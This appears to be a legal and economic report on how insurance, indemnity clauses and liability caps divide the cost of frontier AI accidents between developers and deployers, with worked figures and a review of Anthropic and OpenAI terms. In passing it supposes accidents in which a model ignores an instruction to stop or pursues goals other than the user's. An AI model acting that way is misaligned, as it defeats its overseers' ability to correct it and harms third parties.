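# Allocating liability for frontier AI accidents through insurance and reimbursement clauses

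## How insurance and reimbursement clauses divide the cost of an accident

Under liability insurance, an insurer pays compensation that its policyholder owes to other people. A reimbursement clause, which lawyers usually call an indemnity, is a term in a business contract that requires one party to repay the other for losses from an accident. Companies that work together on something risky commonly use both, so that they know in advance who will pay for an accident.

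Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, often reaches the public through two businesses. The developer trains a model and offers it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own product or operations. An accident may harm a third party, someone who has no contract with either. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect many firms to build on the models of a handful of developers. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a study of US law co-written by staff of the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, they write that the worst failures could bring damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover.

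After a frontier AI accident, the company that owes the victim damages, the one that pays first and the one that bears the final cost may all be different. For example, a deployer may owe the damages, its insurer may pay them, and the developer may bear the final cost because it had promised to repay losses of that sort. Tort law, which deals with injuries outside any contract, determines who owes the damages. Who pays first and who bears the final cost depend on insurance policies, contracts and how much money each company has.

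### Who owes the victim

Most liability for accidents is based on fault. Under negligence law, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant owes compensation no matter how careful it was, as long as the harm came from an activity or product that the rule covers.

Weil and colleagues find four routes by which US courts could hold someone liable for harm from an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal), and all four have gaps. In negligence, the victim would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the injury, which is hard while nobody knows how to prevent many AI failures. Product liability is strict in name, but most states judge a design by asking whether a feasible alternative would have been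 safer without comparable sacrifices in price or performance, which comes close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. It also applies only to commercial sellers of products, and a court might classify an AI agent as a service.

The remaining two routes are more speculative. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies to uncommon activities, such as blasting with dynamite, whose risk stays high even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil and colleagues doubt that most courts would extend it to AI agents unless some major event pushed them to. Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, so to apply it, a court would have to treat the AI system as something like an employee.

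They expect liability for malfunctions, and for systems that pursue goals other than the user's, to fall mostly on developers and providers. A business that uses a system can also be at fault if it knew or should have known the system's limits and still used it dangerously. People who misuse a system would owe damages, but many would be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay.

Sometimes the developer and the deployer are both at fault for a single injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the damages from either one, and the defendants have to divide the cost between themselves. Under several liability, each defendant owes the victim only its own share. If one defendant cannot pay, the other must cover the shortfall under joint and several liability, but the victim bears it under several liability.

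American states apply different rules. In *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026), the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer counts seven states with pure joint and several liability and fourteen with pure several liability. The other twenty-nine, including California, New York and Texas, hold a defendant liable for the entire verdict only if its share of the fault reaches a set percentage.

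A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from the other wrongdoer, which is called contribution. If the victim has sued only one of them, that defendant may be able to bring the other into the same case. Otherwise, FindLaw explains, it has to sue separately once the court has decided the defendant's own liability. In England and Wales, under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, a court sets whatever share is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility, from nothing to complete repayment.

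American contribution rules vary more. Under the *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act* (1955), a model statute that many states have adopted in whole or in part, "pro rata" shares are equal shares, according to a note in Open Casebook's edition. Two defendants would each owe half, even if a jury put most of the fault on one of them. Alabama, with narrow exceptions, allows no contribution between wrongdoers unless they have a valid reimbursement agreement, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer.

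### What the insurer pays

An insured defendant pays the first part of a loss, called the retention, before the insurer pays. Insurance lawyers distinguish a self-insured retention from a deductible mainly by who pays first. With a self-insured retention, according to the law firm Johnson & Bell, the policyholder generally handles claims itself and reports to the insurer only those likely to exceed the retained amount. With a deductible, the insurer takes over the defence and pays on the policyholder's behalf. Legal fees can push the policyholder's costs above the retention because, as IRMI notes in *Self-Insured Retentions versus Deductibles*, the policyholder pays all the costs of defending a claim until the loss exceeds the retention, and those costs do not count towards it.

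A bankrupt policyholder may be unable to pay its retention, and its insurer may then argue that it owes nothing either. Many liability policies require the policyholder to pay the entire claim before seeking reimbursement from the insurer (Bronte, 2004). In *An Expanding View on Satisfying the Self-Insured Retention*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg argues that insolvency should not release the insurer. It gives the example of an insolvent company that has $5 million of cover above a $500,000 retention and faces a $3 million judgment. The firm argues that the insurer should subtract the retention and pay the remaining $2.5 million. A federal court in California also sided against releasing the insurer in *Phillips v. Noetic Specialty Insurance Company* (2013), but the outcome depends on the policy's wording and the state.

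The insurer pays losses above the retention up to the limit, which is the most it will pay per claim or per policy period. If the limit applies to a whole period, an accident in March can use up coverage the policyholder needs in October. The policyholder pays anything above the limit.

An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, whatever its size. US insurers often start from a standard general liability policy drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO) and adjust it with standard amendments called endorsements. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial General Liability Endorsements* (2003), an endorsement whose number begins with 20 adds an insured party, and one whose number begins with 21 adds an exclusion. Some insurers now exclude AI. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI gives what the industry calls silent AI cover. The uninsured cost is the part of a loss that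 no insurer pays, whether because of a retention, a limit, an exclusion or the lack of any policy.

Endorsements of the 20 series create additional insureds, which are parties covered under someone else's policy, usually because a contract requires it. ISO's *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2006) allows for this by defining "insured" as anyone who qualifies under the policy's section on who is an insured, a wider group than the named policyholder. A developer could require each deployer to add it as an additional insured. The developer could then claim directly on the deployer's insurer, which would be useful if the deployer went bankrupt. The two companies would normally share the same policy limit, so adding the developer would not increase the total cover. If the developer's own policy also covers the loss, Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer explain that the two insurers divide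 the payment mainly by the "other insurance" clauses in their policies, with little regard to who was at fault.

### What the two businesses promise each other

A reimbursement clause can apply where insurance has not settled who bears the loss, and often where it has. Contribution splits a loss between wrongdoers, whereas a reimbursement clause can shift all of it, including the part caused by the reimbursed party's own fault, if the wording is broad enough and the law permits. It can also replace the shares a court would have chosen. The UK Parliament's 1978 Act expressly preserves contractual rights to indemnity and contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution, provided they would be enforceable without the Act.

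A promise to repay someone else's damages is useful only if the company making it can pay, so ACC Docket's *Legal Tech*, a guide to AI contracts for in-house lawyers, advises making sure that adequate insurance backs the promise. The company's ordinary liability policy may not be enough, because the promise creates a liability the company would not otherwise have had, and the insurer pays only if the policy covers liability assumed by contract.

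A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other, often to a fixed sum or to the fees under the contract. Whether it also limits a reimbursement promise depends on the drafting. According to ACC Docket, a cap generally applies to direct damages between the parties, and it doesn't limit a promise to cover third-party claims unless the contract says so. Depending on a single sentence in a contract with a $10 million cap, either the deployer or the developer may therefore owe the other far more than $10 million.

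### Recovery after the insurer has paid

An insurer that has paid a claim can pursue whoever its policyholder could have pursued for the loss, which is called subrogation. The insurer gets only the rights its policyholder had, so what it can recover depends partly on the policyholder's contracts. If the developer has agreed to a cap on what it can claim from the deployer, the cap also applies to the developer's insurer. If the deployer has promised to repay the developer, the developer's insurer can normally enforce that promise.

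Contracts often include a waiver of subrogation, in which a party gives up in advance its insurer's right to recover a paid claim from the other party. The waiver is usually meant to stop one partner's insurer from suing the other partner after an accident. Insurers commonly allow such waivers if the policyholder makes them before the loss, but a policyholder that signs one without permission may endanger its own cover.

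An insurer's right of reimbursement is a claim against its own policyholder. It lets the insurer recover money it had to pay victims outside the agreed cover, for instance when a statute made it pay even though the policyholder had broken the terms of the policy. A deductible works in a similar way on a smaller scale. IRMI notes that state law requires workers' compensation insurers to pay claims from the first dollar unless the employer qualifies to insure itself, so other employers can bear part of the cost only through a deductible. The insurer pays the injured worker the full sum and then collects the deductible from the employer. The insurer, rather than the victim, therefore bears the risk that the policyholder is insolvent, and Business Law Today's *Treatment of Deductibles and Self-Insured Retentions in Bankruptcy* reports that insurers often hold collateral for these debts.

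### A contract cannot bind a third party

None of these arrangements takes away a victim's claim. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". The employer in that case had argued that an employee's agreement to arbitrate disputes limited what a federal agency could win for him in court, but the agency had not signed the agreement.

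In *Harley-Davidson, Incorporated v. Minstar, Incorporated*, Posner (1994) applied the same idea to reimbursement clauses. Harley-Davidson owned a factory in Pennsylvania. Its predecessor had bought the factory and promised to indemnify the seller against all liabilities of the business. The land turned out to be contaminated, and Harley-Davidson had to pay for the clean-up. It sued the seller's side for contribution under the federal Superfund statute. One sentence of the statute provides that no indemnity can transfer liability, and the next provides that nothing bars an agreement to indemnify. Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, reconciled the two by explaining that "the indemnified party remains fully liable to whomever he has wronged" but has someone to share the expense with. The promise was enforceable between the companies, and it defeated Harley-Davidson's claim.

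Posner compared this with car insurance. A driver who has injured someone cannot require the victim to sue the insurance company instead, and in most states, he added, the victim could not sue the insurer directly anyway. A cap in a contract between developer and deployer likewise does not reduce a third party's claim. A limit binds a victim only if the victim agreed to it or a statute imposed it, and a third party in the sense used here has not agreed to any limit. Under England's 1978 Act, a wrongdoer whose liability to the victim was limited by an agreement made before the accident cannot owe more than that limit in contribution.

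### A $400 million accident

Suppose an AI system causes an accident, and a third party wins a $400 million judgment for which the developer and the deployer are jointly and severally liable. The court puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the deployer, so their shares are $280 million and $120 million. The deployer has $60 million in assets and a policy that pays $50 million above a $5 million retention. The developer is solvent and has a $200 million policy with no retention. Both policies cover liability assumed by contract. Suppose also that there are no legal costs and that the deployer has no other creditors.

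The third party will probably seek the whole sum from the developer, since only the developer can pay it. The developer's insurer pays $200 million, the developer pays the other $200 million, and the two then try to recover what they can from the deployer and its insurer. The final cost, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

| Arrangement | Deployer itself | Deployer's insurer | Developer's insurer | Developer itself |
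|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No reimbursement clause | 60 | 50 | 200 | 90 |
| (b) Deployer promises full reimbursement | 60 | 50 | 200 | 90 |
| (c) Developer promises full reimbursement | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| (d) No clause, and the deployer's policy excludes AI | 60 | 0 | 200 | 140 |

With no clause, the deployer's side (the deployer and its insurer together) owes $120 million in contribution. The deployer pays its $5 million retention and the insurer pays $50 million, leaving $65 million owed. The deployer has only $55 million left, so it pays all of that and falls $10 million short. The developer's side therefore bears $290 million, which is its own $280 million plus the $10 million the deployer could not pay.

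If the deployer has promised full reimbursement, it owes $400 million instead of $120 million. But it has only $110 million, which would not cover even the smaller amount, so the clause is worth nothing to the developer in this accident.

If the developer instead promises to reimburse the deployer, it can no longer claim contribution from the deployer and must repay anything the third party collects from the deployer. The developer and its insurer therefore bear the entire $400 million, while the deployer keeps its $60 million and stays in business. The clause moves $110 million, all of it onto the developer itself, because its insurer would have reached its limit even without the clause.

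In case (d) the deployer has $60 million and no cover, and the developer's side bears $340 million. The developer pays the $50 million that the exclusion saves the deployer's insurer, though it is not a party to that policy and may never have read it. The split between the developer and its own insurer also assumes that money recovered from the deployer first reimburses the developer for what it paid above its limit. If the $110 million recovered in case (a) went to the insurer first, the insurer would bear $90 million and the developer $200 million.

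A promise, then, moves cost only as far as the promisor can pay, and how far that is depends on the size of the accident. Call the damages L, in millions of dollars. Without a clause the deployer's side pays 30% of L or $110 million, whichever is less. With the deployer's promise it pays L or $110 million, whichever is less. In a $100 million accident the promise raises its bill from $30 million to $100 million, which is just what the developer wanted. The effect is greatest at $110 million, where the promise moves $77 million. It then shrinks, and from about $367 million upwards it is nil, because 30% of the damages already takes everything the deployer's side has. The clause does its work in middling accidents and none in the largest ones. (A company that stands to lose no more than it owns also has less reason to take care.)

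If the deployer has a larger policy, of $200 million above the same retention, it and its insurer can pay $260 million between them. They would pay the deployer's $120 million share without the clause and the full $260 million with it, leaving $140 million for the developer's side to pay. The promise now shifts $140 million to the deployer's side. The deployer's insurer pays $85 million of that, and has presumably charged for the risk. The deployer pays the other $55 million, which is all it has left after its retention.

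A liability cap works by cancelling a debt, so it needs no funds to back it. Suppose the contract limits everything the deployer can owe the developer, including contribution, to $20 million. If the third party collects the full $400 million from the developer, the deployer pays the developer $20 million and the developer's side bears the other $380 million. The third party can still choose to collect from the deployer, and the cap does not limit that claim.

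State law also changes the figures, though less than one might expect. Equal shares under the 1955 model statute would raise the deployer's debt in case (a) to $200 million but would not change the outcome, since the deployer's side has only $110 million. In a state where a defendant with 50% of the fault is liable for all the damages, the developer, at 70%, still has to cover the shortfall. In Alabama, if a third party collected only from the developer, the developer would have no contribution claim. The deployer's promise to reimburse the developer, worthless elsewhere, would then bring in $110 million.

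Several liability makes the largest difference, because the third party takes over the risk that the deployer cannot pay. With no clause, the developer pays $280 million and the deployer's side pays $110 million of its $120 million, so the third party is $10 million short. The developer's promise in case (c) could close that gap if it obliges the developer to pay as soon as a court holds the deployer liable, not only after the deployer has paid. The deployer's promise in case (b) could widen the gap, because the deployer would owe $120 million to the third party and $280 million to the developer, with only $110 million to pay both. If they shared that money in proportion to their claims, the third party would get $33 million and the developer $77 million, leaving the third party $87 million short.

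## What economic theory says about who should bear the cost

In the $400 million accident above, the developer's promise moved $110 million of the cost from the deployer's side to the developer. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so economists judge such a promise mainly by how it changes the two companies' behaviour beforehand. The usual aim is to keep the total cost of accidents low, counting the harm itself, spending on precautions and the burden of bearing risk.

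### The case for leaving it to contract

If bargaining cost nothing, people would take the same precautions whoever was liable for the harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, showed this with a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he has to pay the farmer that $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he loses that payment if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him. Liability therefore affects how much money each man ends up with, but not the size of the herd.

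Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they leave things as they are, so it matters who was liable to begin with. The result for free bargaining is now known as the Coase theorem. But Medema (2020) writes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never intended to offer a theorem, and that his negotiating neighbours were "little more than a convenient fiction" for exposing errors in the economics of his day.

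Where people cannot bargain cheaply, a court or legislature can try to put the cost where a bargain would have put it. One rule of thumb is to look for the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider*, a short lesson on tort law, traces the idea to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi argued that in some situations that party should pay for preventing the problem.

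A developer and a deployer already have a contract, so they can add a clause about accidents at little extra cost. Suppose the deployer could prevent $10 million of expected harm by spending $2 million, while the developer would have to spend $5 million to prevent the same harm. The deployer will spend the $2 million if it bears the loss. If the developer bears the loss, it would rather pay the deployer $3 million to prevent the harm than spend $5 million itself. The simplest contract puts the loss on the deployer and adjusts the price of the service to compensate. If neither company can prevent the accident, they can assign the loss to whichever has larger reserves or cheaper insurance. The main argument for letting the companies decide is that they know their own business better than a judge does.

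All of this assumes that both companies are well informed, that they can pay what they promise, and that everyone affected takes part in the bargain, as Coase's farmer did. A third party injured by an AI system takes no part in it, so the developer and the deployer will try to minimise their own combined costs. If the law makes them pay for all the harm, those are also society's costs, and the companies have good reason to write a good contract. If they can avoid paying for some of the harm, they have no reason to bargain over that part.

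### A deployer with too little to lose

If an accident has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $20 million. If the deployer can cut that chance to 1% by spending $2 million on care, the expected harm falls to $10 million, and society gains $8 million after subtracting the cost of the care.

The deployer has $60 million in assets and no insurance. Assume for now that it is the only company liable. It can lose at most $60 million, however bad the accident, so taking care reduces its expected loss only from $1.2 million to $0.6 million. Care would cost $2 million to save $0.6 million, so the deployer takes none. It would need more than $200 million in assets for this precaution to save more than it costs.

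Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general theory. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident with that much care, and h the harm, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, an uninsured, risk-neutral company with assets y smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y instead. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

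Shavell also found that such companies take on too many risky projects. With proper care, the project in this example costs society $2 million in care and $10 million in expected harm, so it should go ahead only if it is worth more than $12 million. But the deployer will go ahead for any profit above $1.2 million.

Negligence law reduces the problem somewhat, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, care only reduces its chance of having to pay. A deployer with $150 million would save $1.5 million by taking care under strict liability and $3 million under negligence, so it would spend the $2 million on care only under negligence. A deployer with $60 million would save $1.2 million under negligence, which is still less than the $2 million cost. These savings depend on a court being able to identify the right precaution, which Weil and colleagues expect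 to be hard for many AI failures.

### Making a solvent developer pay the rest

If the developer is jointly and severally liable and can pay whatever the deployer cannot, the deployer still stands to lose $60 million and the developer stands to lose the other $940 million. The deployer's care would reduce the developer's expected loss by $9.4 million, so the developer has good reason to pay for it. A discount of $1.5 million would be enough, because care also reduces the deployer's own expected loss by $0.6 million.

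If the developer had promised to reimburse the deployer in full, the deployer would want the whole $2 million, but the developer would also save the whole $10 million. Either way, the two companies have $8 million to share. Coase's result holds again because together they now face the full cost of the accident.

But the developer must be able to check that the deployer has taken the care. Otherwise the deployer can accept the discount and skip the precaution. A contractual penalty for having an accident would not help, because the deployer already stands to lose $60 million, which is the most it can lose. A bonus for avoiding an accident would have to be about $140 million to make the $2 million precaution worthwhile for the deployer, and the developer would never pay that to save $9.4 million. Without a way to check, the developer could only charge about $18.8 million for the 2% risk or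 turn the customer away. The high price would discourage projects that are worth less than the harm they risk, but it would not make the remaining ones safer. Since care is worth $8 million more than it costs, verifying it would be worthwhile at any cost below $8 million.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, modelled much the same problem for products such as guns and lawnmowers. In their model, manufacturers compete perfectly and can always pay damages. Manufacturers and buyers can both make accidents less likely. Buyers can see how safe a product is before buying it, but manufacturers cannot see or control what buyers do with it. Liability is strict, and in the basic version all buyers are alike.

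Hay and Spier found that buyers alone should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they cause. They will then use the product carefully, and will pay extra for a safer one because it spares them damages later. If buyers cannot pay for all the harm, the best strict liability rule makes them pay as much as they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. Buyers still take too little care, just as the deployer does here. But manufacturers have the right incentive to make products safer, and the price includes the expected harm, so people do not buy too many.

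The result weakens once buyers differ. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make and whose buyers have no money to pay damages. Of every hundred buyers, ninety-nine cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If the manufacturer is not liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys, which is the best outcome. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to spread the $300 over a hundred customers and charge $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave, and the price for the remaining buyer rises to $310. The total benefit per hundred buyers falls from about $296 to one cent.

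Similarly, a developer that could not tell careful deployers from reckless ones would charge everyone for the average risk, and could lose careful customers whose projects were worth doing. A manufacturer may also not know which buyers can pay for accidents. Holding the manufacturer liable then leads solvent buyers to purchase products that are safer than they need to be. Hay and Spier prefer manufacturer liability only when insolvent buyers make up a large enough share of the market.

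Frontier AI differs from a lawnmower in how much control the seller keeps and how much the buyer knows. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers with employers, who can supervise and dismiss their workers. A developer that runs its model on its own computers is somewhere in between, since it can monitor requests and cut off a customer. A developer that lets customers download the model has much less control. Buyers in the economic model know exactly how safe the product is, but a deployer may be unable to judge how an AI model will behave.

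### When both companies need to take care

Many accidents depend on what both companies do. Suppose both are solvent, and each could spend $6 million to lower the probability of the $1 billion accident by one percentage point. Each precaution would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so both companies should take theirs. But if they split the loss equally, each saves only $5 million by taking its precaution, so neither does. A company must bear at least 60% of the loss before the $6 million is worth spending, so no split of the loss will lead both companies to act.

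If only one company can observe the other's care, that company should bear the whole loss, provided that it can pay, because its own care is hidden. A deployer that can see what the developer does could agree to bear the loss, and would then take its own precautions and pay the developer to take precautions too. This is why making solvent buyers liable works so well in Hay and Spier's model. If only the developer can observe the deployer's care, the developer should bear the loss instead.

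The developer and deployer of a frontier model may not see enough of what the other does. They could make reimbursement depend on conduct, so that the developer covers the deployer's losses unless the deployer has ignored agreed limits on what the system may do. That gives both a reason to take care, but only if a court or arbitrator can later find out what each did. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a draft state report about frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) expect transparency rules and independent evaluations to help with such contracts, because companies that know more about the risks can divide liability more efficiently.

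### Insurance can strengthen or weaken care

An insurer that covers the whole $1 billion can do what the solvent developer did. Leaving aside its expenses and profit, it would charge the deployer $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the deployer would spend $2 million on the precaution to save $10 million in premiums.

But the discount alone could cover the $2 million cost of care only if the policy limit were at least $200 million. With a limit of $50 million, as in the $400 million example, care would lower expected claims by only $0.5 million, so the insurer could not offer a discount close to the cost of care.

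The deployer is also unlikely to buy so much insurance by choice. Uninsured, it faces an expected loss of $1.2 million. With full cover, it would spend $12 million on the premium and care, and 94% of the premium would pay for losses it could not have paid itself. Shavell concludes that a risk-neutral company would not buy cover in this position, and that a risk-averse one would do so only if its assets were above a certain level. This is one reason to make insurance compulsory, as Cristian Trout has proposed for frontier AI. Weil and Arnold add that compulsory insurance is no substitute for liability. If companies do not owe damages for the harm they cause, premiums will not reflect the risk.

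If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge the same premium whatever the deployer does, so a fully insured deployer saves nothing by being careful. The tendency of insured people to take less care is called moral hazard. Insurance did not reduce care in the example so far, because the uninsured deployer already took none. It would reduce care if a cheaper precaution, costing $550,000, also cut the risk from 2% to 1%. An uninsured deployer would take that precaution because it saves an expected $600,000, but a deployer with full cover and a fixed premium would not.

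Partial cover can have the same effect for a less obvious reason, which Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calls premium-related moral hazard. If the deployer buys $750 million of cover for $15 million, a $1 billion accident still leaves it owing $250 million and bankrupt, so the policy has not protected any of its own money. But paying the premium leaves it with only $45 million to lose. The $550,000 precaution now saves it only $450,000, so the deployer stops taking the precaution.

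Retentions restore some of the incentive. If the deployer has to pay the first $40 million of any loss, it has a reason to spend up to $400,000 on lowering the risk by one percentage point. The $2 million precaution would be worthwhile only with a retention of at least $200 million, which a company with $60 million could not pay. Retentions are therefore better at preventing accidents that a company could afford than at preventing catastrophes.

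Lior (2022) argues in *Insuring AI* that insurers can reduce moral hazard by requiring policyholders to meet safety standards to keep their AI cover valid. Some standards are easier to check than others. Shavell (1986) expected insurers to find it easier to verify that safety devices are installed than to verify how people behave, such as how well an electric utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant. An AI insurer could likewise confirm that a system needs human approval before making a payment, but it would find it much harder to know whether the employee reads each request before approving it.

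For an expensive precaution, the insurer also has to check before the accident that the deployer is following the rules. Penalties afterwards may be too weak because the deployer cannot lose more than it owns. The insurer could threaten to refuse payment if it discovers that the deployer broke the rules, or to pay the victims and claim reimbursement from the deployer. Either way, breaking the rules would expose the deployer to a 2% chance of losing at most $60 million, so it would spend no more than $1.2 million to avoid that. The threat could therefore persuade it to take the $550,000 precaution but not the $2 million one. Refusing payment would also leave the victims without the cover that was supposed to compensate them.

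Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a rule that allows only companies with a minimum level of assets to take part in the activity. Compulsory insurance does better if insurers can observe how much care companies take. Otherwise, the asset rule may be better, because it does not reduce the care taken by the companies that remain. In the example, requiring a little over $200 million in assets would ensure that every deployer took the $2 million precaution. It would also shut out a deployer with $60 million in assets whose project was worth $50 million, far more than the $20 million of harm it would be expected to cause without any care.

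### Who can prevent frontier AI accidents most cheaply?

Weil and Arnold write that AI companies are "often best positioned to identify cost-effective risk mitigation strategies". They were comparing the companies with policymakers, who would have to prescribe precautions before anyone knew which ones worked best. This is a good argument for liability over detailed regulation, but it does not show whether the developer or the deployer is the least-cost avoider. Weil and Arnold refer to holding companies accountable when they "trained and deployed" a harmful system.

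The argument for making the developer bear the cost is mostly about scale. If 500 deployers each had to spend $2 million to guard against a fault in a model, they would spend $1 billion in total. A developer that could remove the fault for $100 million would be the cheaper avoider. Deployers also cannot retrain the model, and each sees only its own accidents, while the developer may hear about failures from all its customers.

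Deployers decide what an AI system can access. A company that uses an AI agent to draft invoices and also lets it send payments could remove the payment permission at almost no cost. The developer may not know that the agent has this permission. The deployer also chooses how closely its staff supervise the system and which decisions need a person's approval. The developer cannot test its model with every database and machine that a customer might connect to it.

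Each side is probably right about some accidents. The developer is usually better placed to prevent accidents in which a model ignores an instruction to stop, and the deployer to prevent those in which an otherwise harmless mistake becomes expensive because the system had access it did not need. A clause that assigns every loss to one of them will therefore sometimes choose the wrong company. The contract could instead assign losses from model faults to the developer and losses from permissions and supervision to the deployer. But a large accident may well involve both, for instance when a faulty model does $1 billion of damage because someone gave it too much access. The companies would then have to argue about causes, and each would have too little reason to take care if it expected to pay only part of the loss.

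The least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply, is not necessarily the one that should bear the loss. A deployer with $60 million could prevent a $1 billion accident more cheaply than anyone else and still not do so, because it can lose no more than $60 million. For accidents of that size, there is a stronger case for putting the loss on a developer that can pay and letting it require the deployer to take care as a condition of using the model. How well this works depends on how much of the deployer's conduct the developer can observe. The developer may be able to monitor requests to the model, but it cannot easily watch the deployer's staff.

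Weil and Arnold would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to waive and allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. They make this exception because the injured person has no contract with the companies, so the parties cannot reach an efficient bargain. The exception could be read broadly, as stopping a developer and a deployer from dividing the cost of a stranger's injury between themselves, or narrowly, as stopping them only from reducing what the stranger can claim, which a contract between them cannot do anyway. The narrow reading fits their reasoning better, because a reimbursement clause leaves the stranger's claim intact. It also fits their favourable view of allocating liability costs through indemnification.

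Still, a clause that leaves the claim intact can make the accident more likely. If the developer promises to reimburse the deployer in full, the deployer no longer has $60 million at stake and has no financial reason of its own to take even the $550,000 precaution. A developer that could pay the whole $1 billion would lose $10 million in expectation as a result, so it would want to check on the deployer or leave the deployer with part of the loss. A developer that could pay only a small part of the damages would have much less reason to do either. Both companies might be content with that contract, and third parties would bear the extra risk.

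## What contracts between AI developers and deployers say

Many deployers accept the standard terms posted on the developer's website. The developer's main promise in these terms is to cover copyright claims, and the deployer takes on most of the other risks of using the model. Ideally, the two companies would instead assign liability for each kind of accident to whichever of them could both prevent it and pay for it.

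Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one main contract for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service*. The copy posted on 23 November 2026 shows no effective date, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives it as 17 June 2025. ConductAtlas is a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Its summaries are machine-written, so they are less reliable than the contracts.

OpenAI divides its terms between two documents. Its general services agreement was dated 1 December 2025 in the copy that ConductAtlas (2026) saved in May. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and override the general agreement if the two conflict.

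### Copyright claims

In December 2023, Anthropic announced that it would defend business customers against copyright claims and pay the damages. It joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's promise now covers any intellectual property claim over a customer's paid use of its models or the models' output, including claims about training data.

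Anthropic does not reimburse a customer to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own inputs, the customer's changes to the output, or a use the customer should have known would infringe someone's rights. OpenAI has similar exceptions, plus one for customers who switched off or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features. It offers no reimbursement for test versions of its products or for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices.

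Both companies also make an exception for output that the customer has combined with technology the company didn't supply, which most deployers do when they build a model into a product. Anthropic withdraws its protection only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. OpenAI's exception has no such limit, so on a literal reading a deployer could lose the protection just by using the output in its own app.

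The economic case for making the developer pay applies to copyright claims, since the developer chose the training data and the customer usually cannot see it. The same argument applies to many faults in a model's behaviour, but Anthropic's promise covers only intellectual property claims.

### What the customer owes, and the cap

In return, Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment if a third party's claim relates to their inputs, or to a use of the model that breaks certain rules. Many of those rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 12 November. The policy also binds the people who use a deployer's product. The law firm Marks & Clerk points out in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), its note on the new policy, that a company with a Claude-based chatbot on its website may therefore be responsible for what visitors do with it.

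According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims, including OpenAI's legal costs, that arise from their use of its services or their breach of the agreement. If that summary is right, OpenAI can claim reimbursement without showing that the customer broke a rule.

Anthropic supplies its models "as is", with no warranty that the output is accurate. It caps each party's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same 12-month limit on what a customer can recover from OpenAI. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that every major provider disclaims accuracy and that 12 months' fees is the typical cap. It adds that Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use the output of Copilot, its AI assistant.

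Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to either side's promise to reimburse the other. A customer that pays $100,000 a year could receive millions from Anthropic after a copyright claim, or owe Anthropic millions after breaching the Usage Policy. This seems unusual, since Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, another law firm's guide, states that most AI contracts apply the cap to reimbursement. If so, Anthropic's customers could recover more than most AI customers, but could also owe more.

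### Who answers for an agent's actions

*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, published by the law firm Dickinson Wright in November 2026, reported that "one of the biggest builders" of AI agents had updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The claim remains unconfirmed. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Commercial Terms did not contain the phrase "solely responsible". OpenAI's Service Terms use it twice, both times more narrowly. Customers who build their own versions of ChatGPT are solely responsible for the content and settings they add and for output based on them, and customers who connect ChatGPT to outside software are "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps".

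OpenAI has a separate section of rules for "dots and related agentic features" (dots are its autonomous agents). ConductAtlas dates these rules to a change on 30 September 2026. The main clause is "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf."

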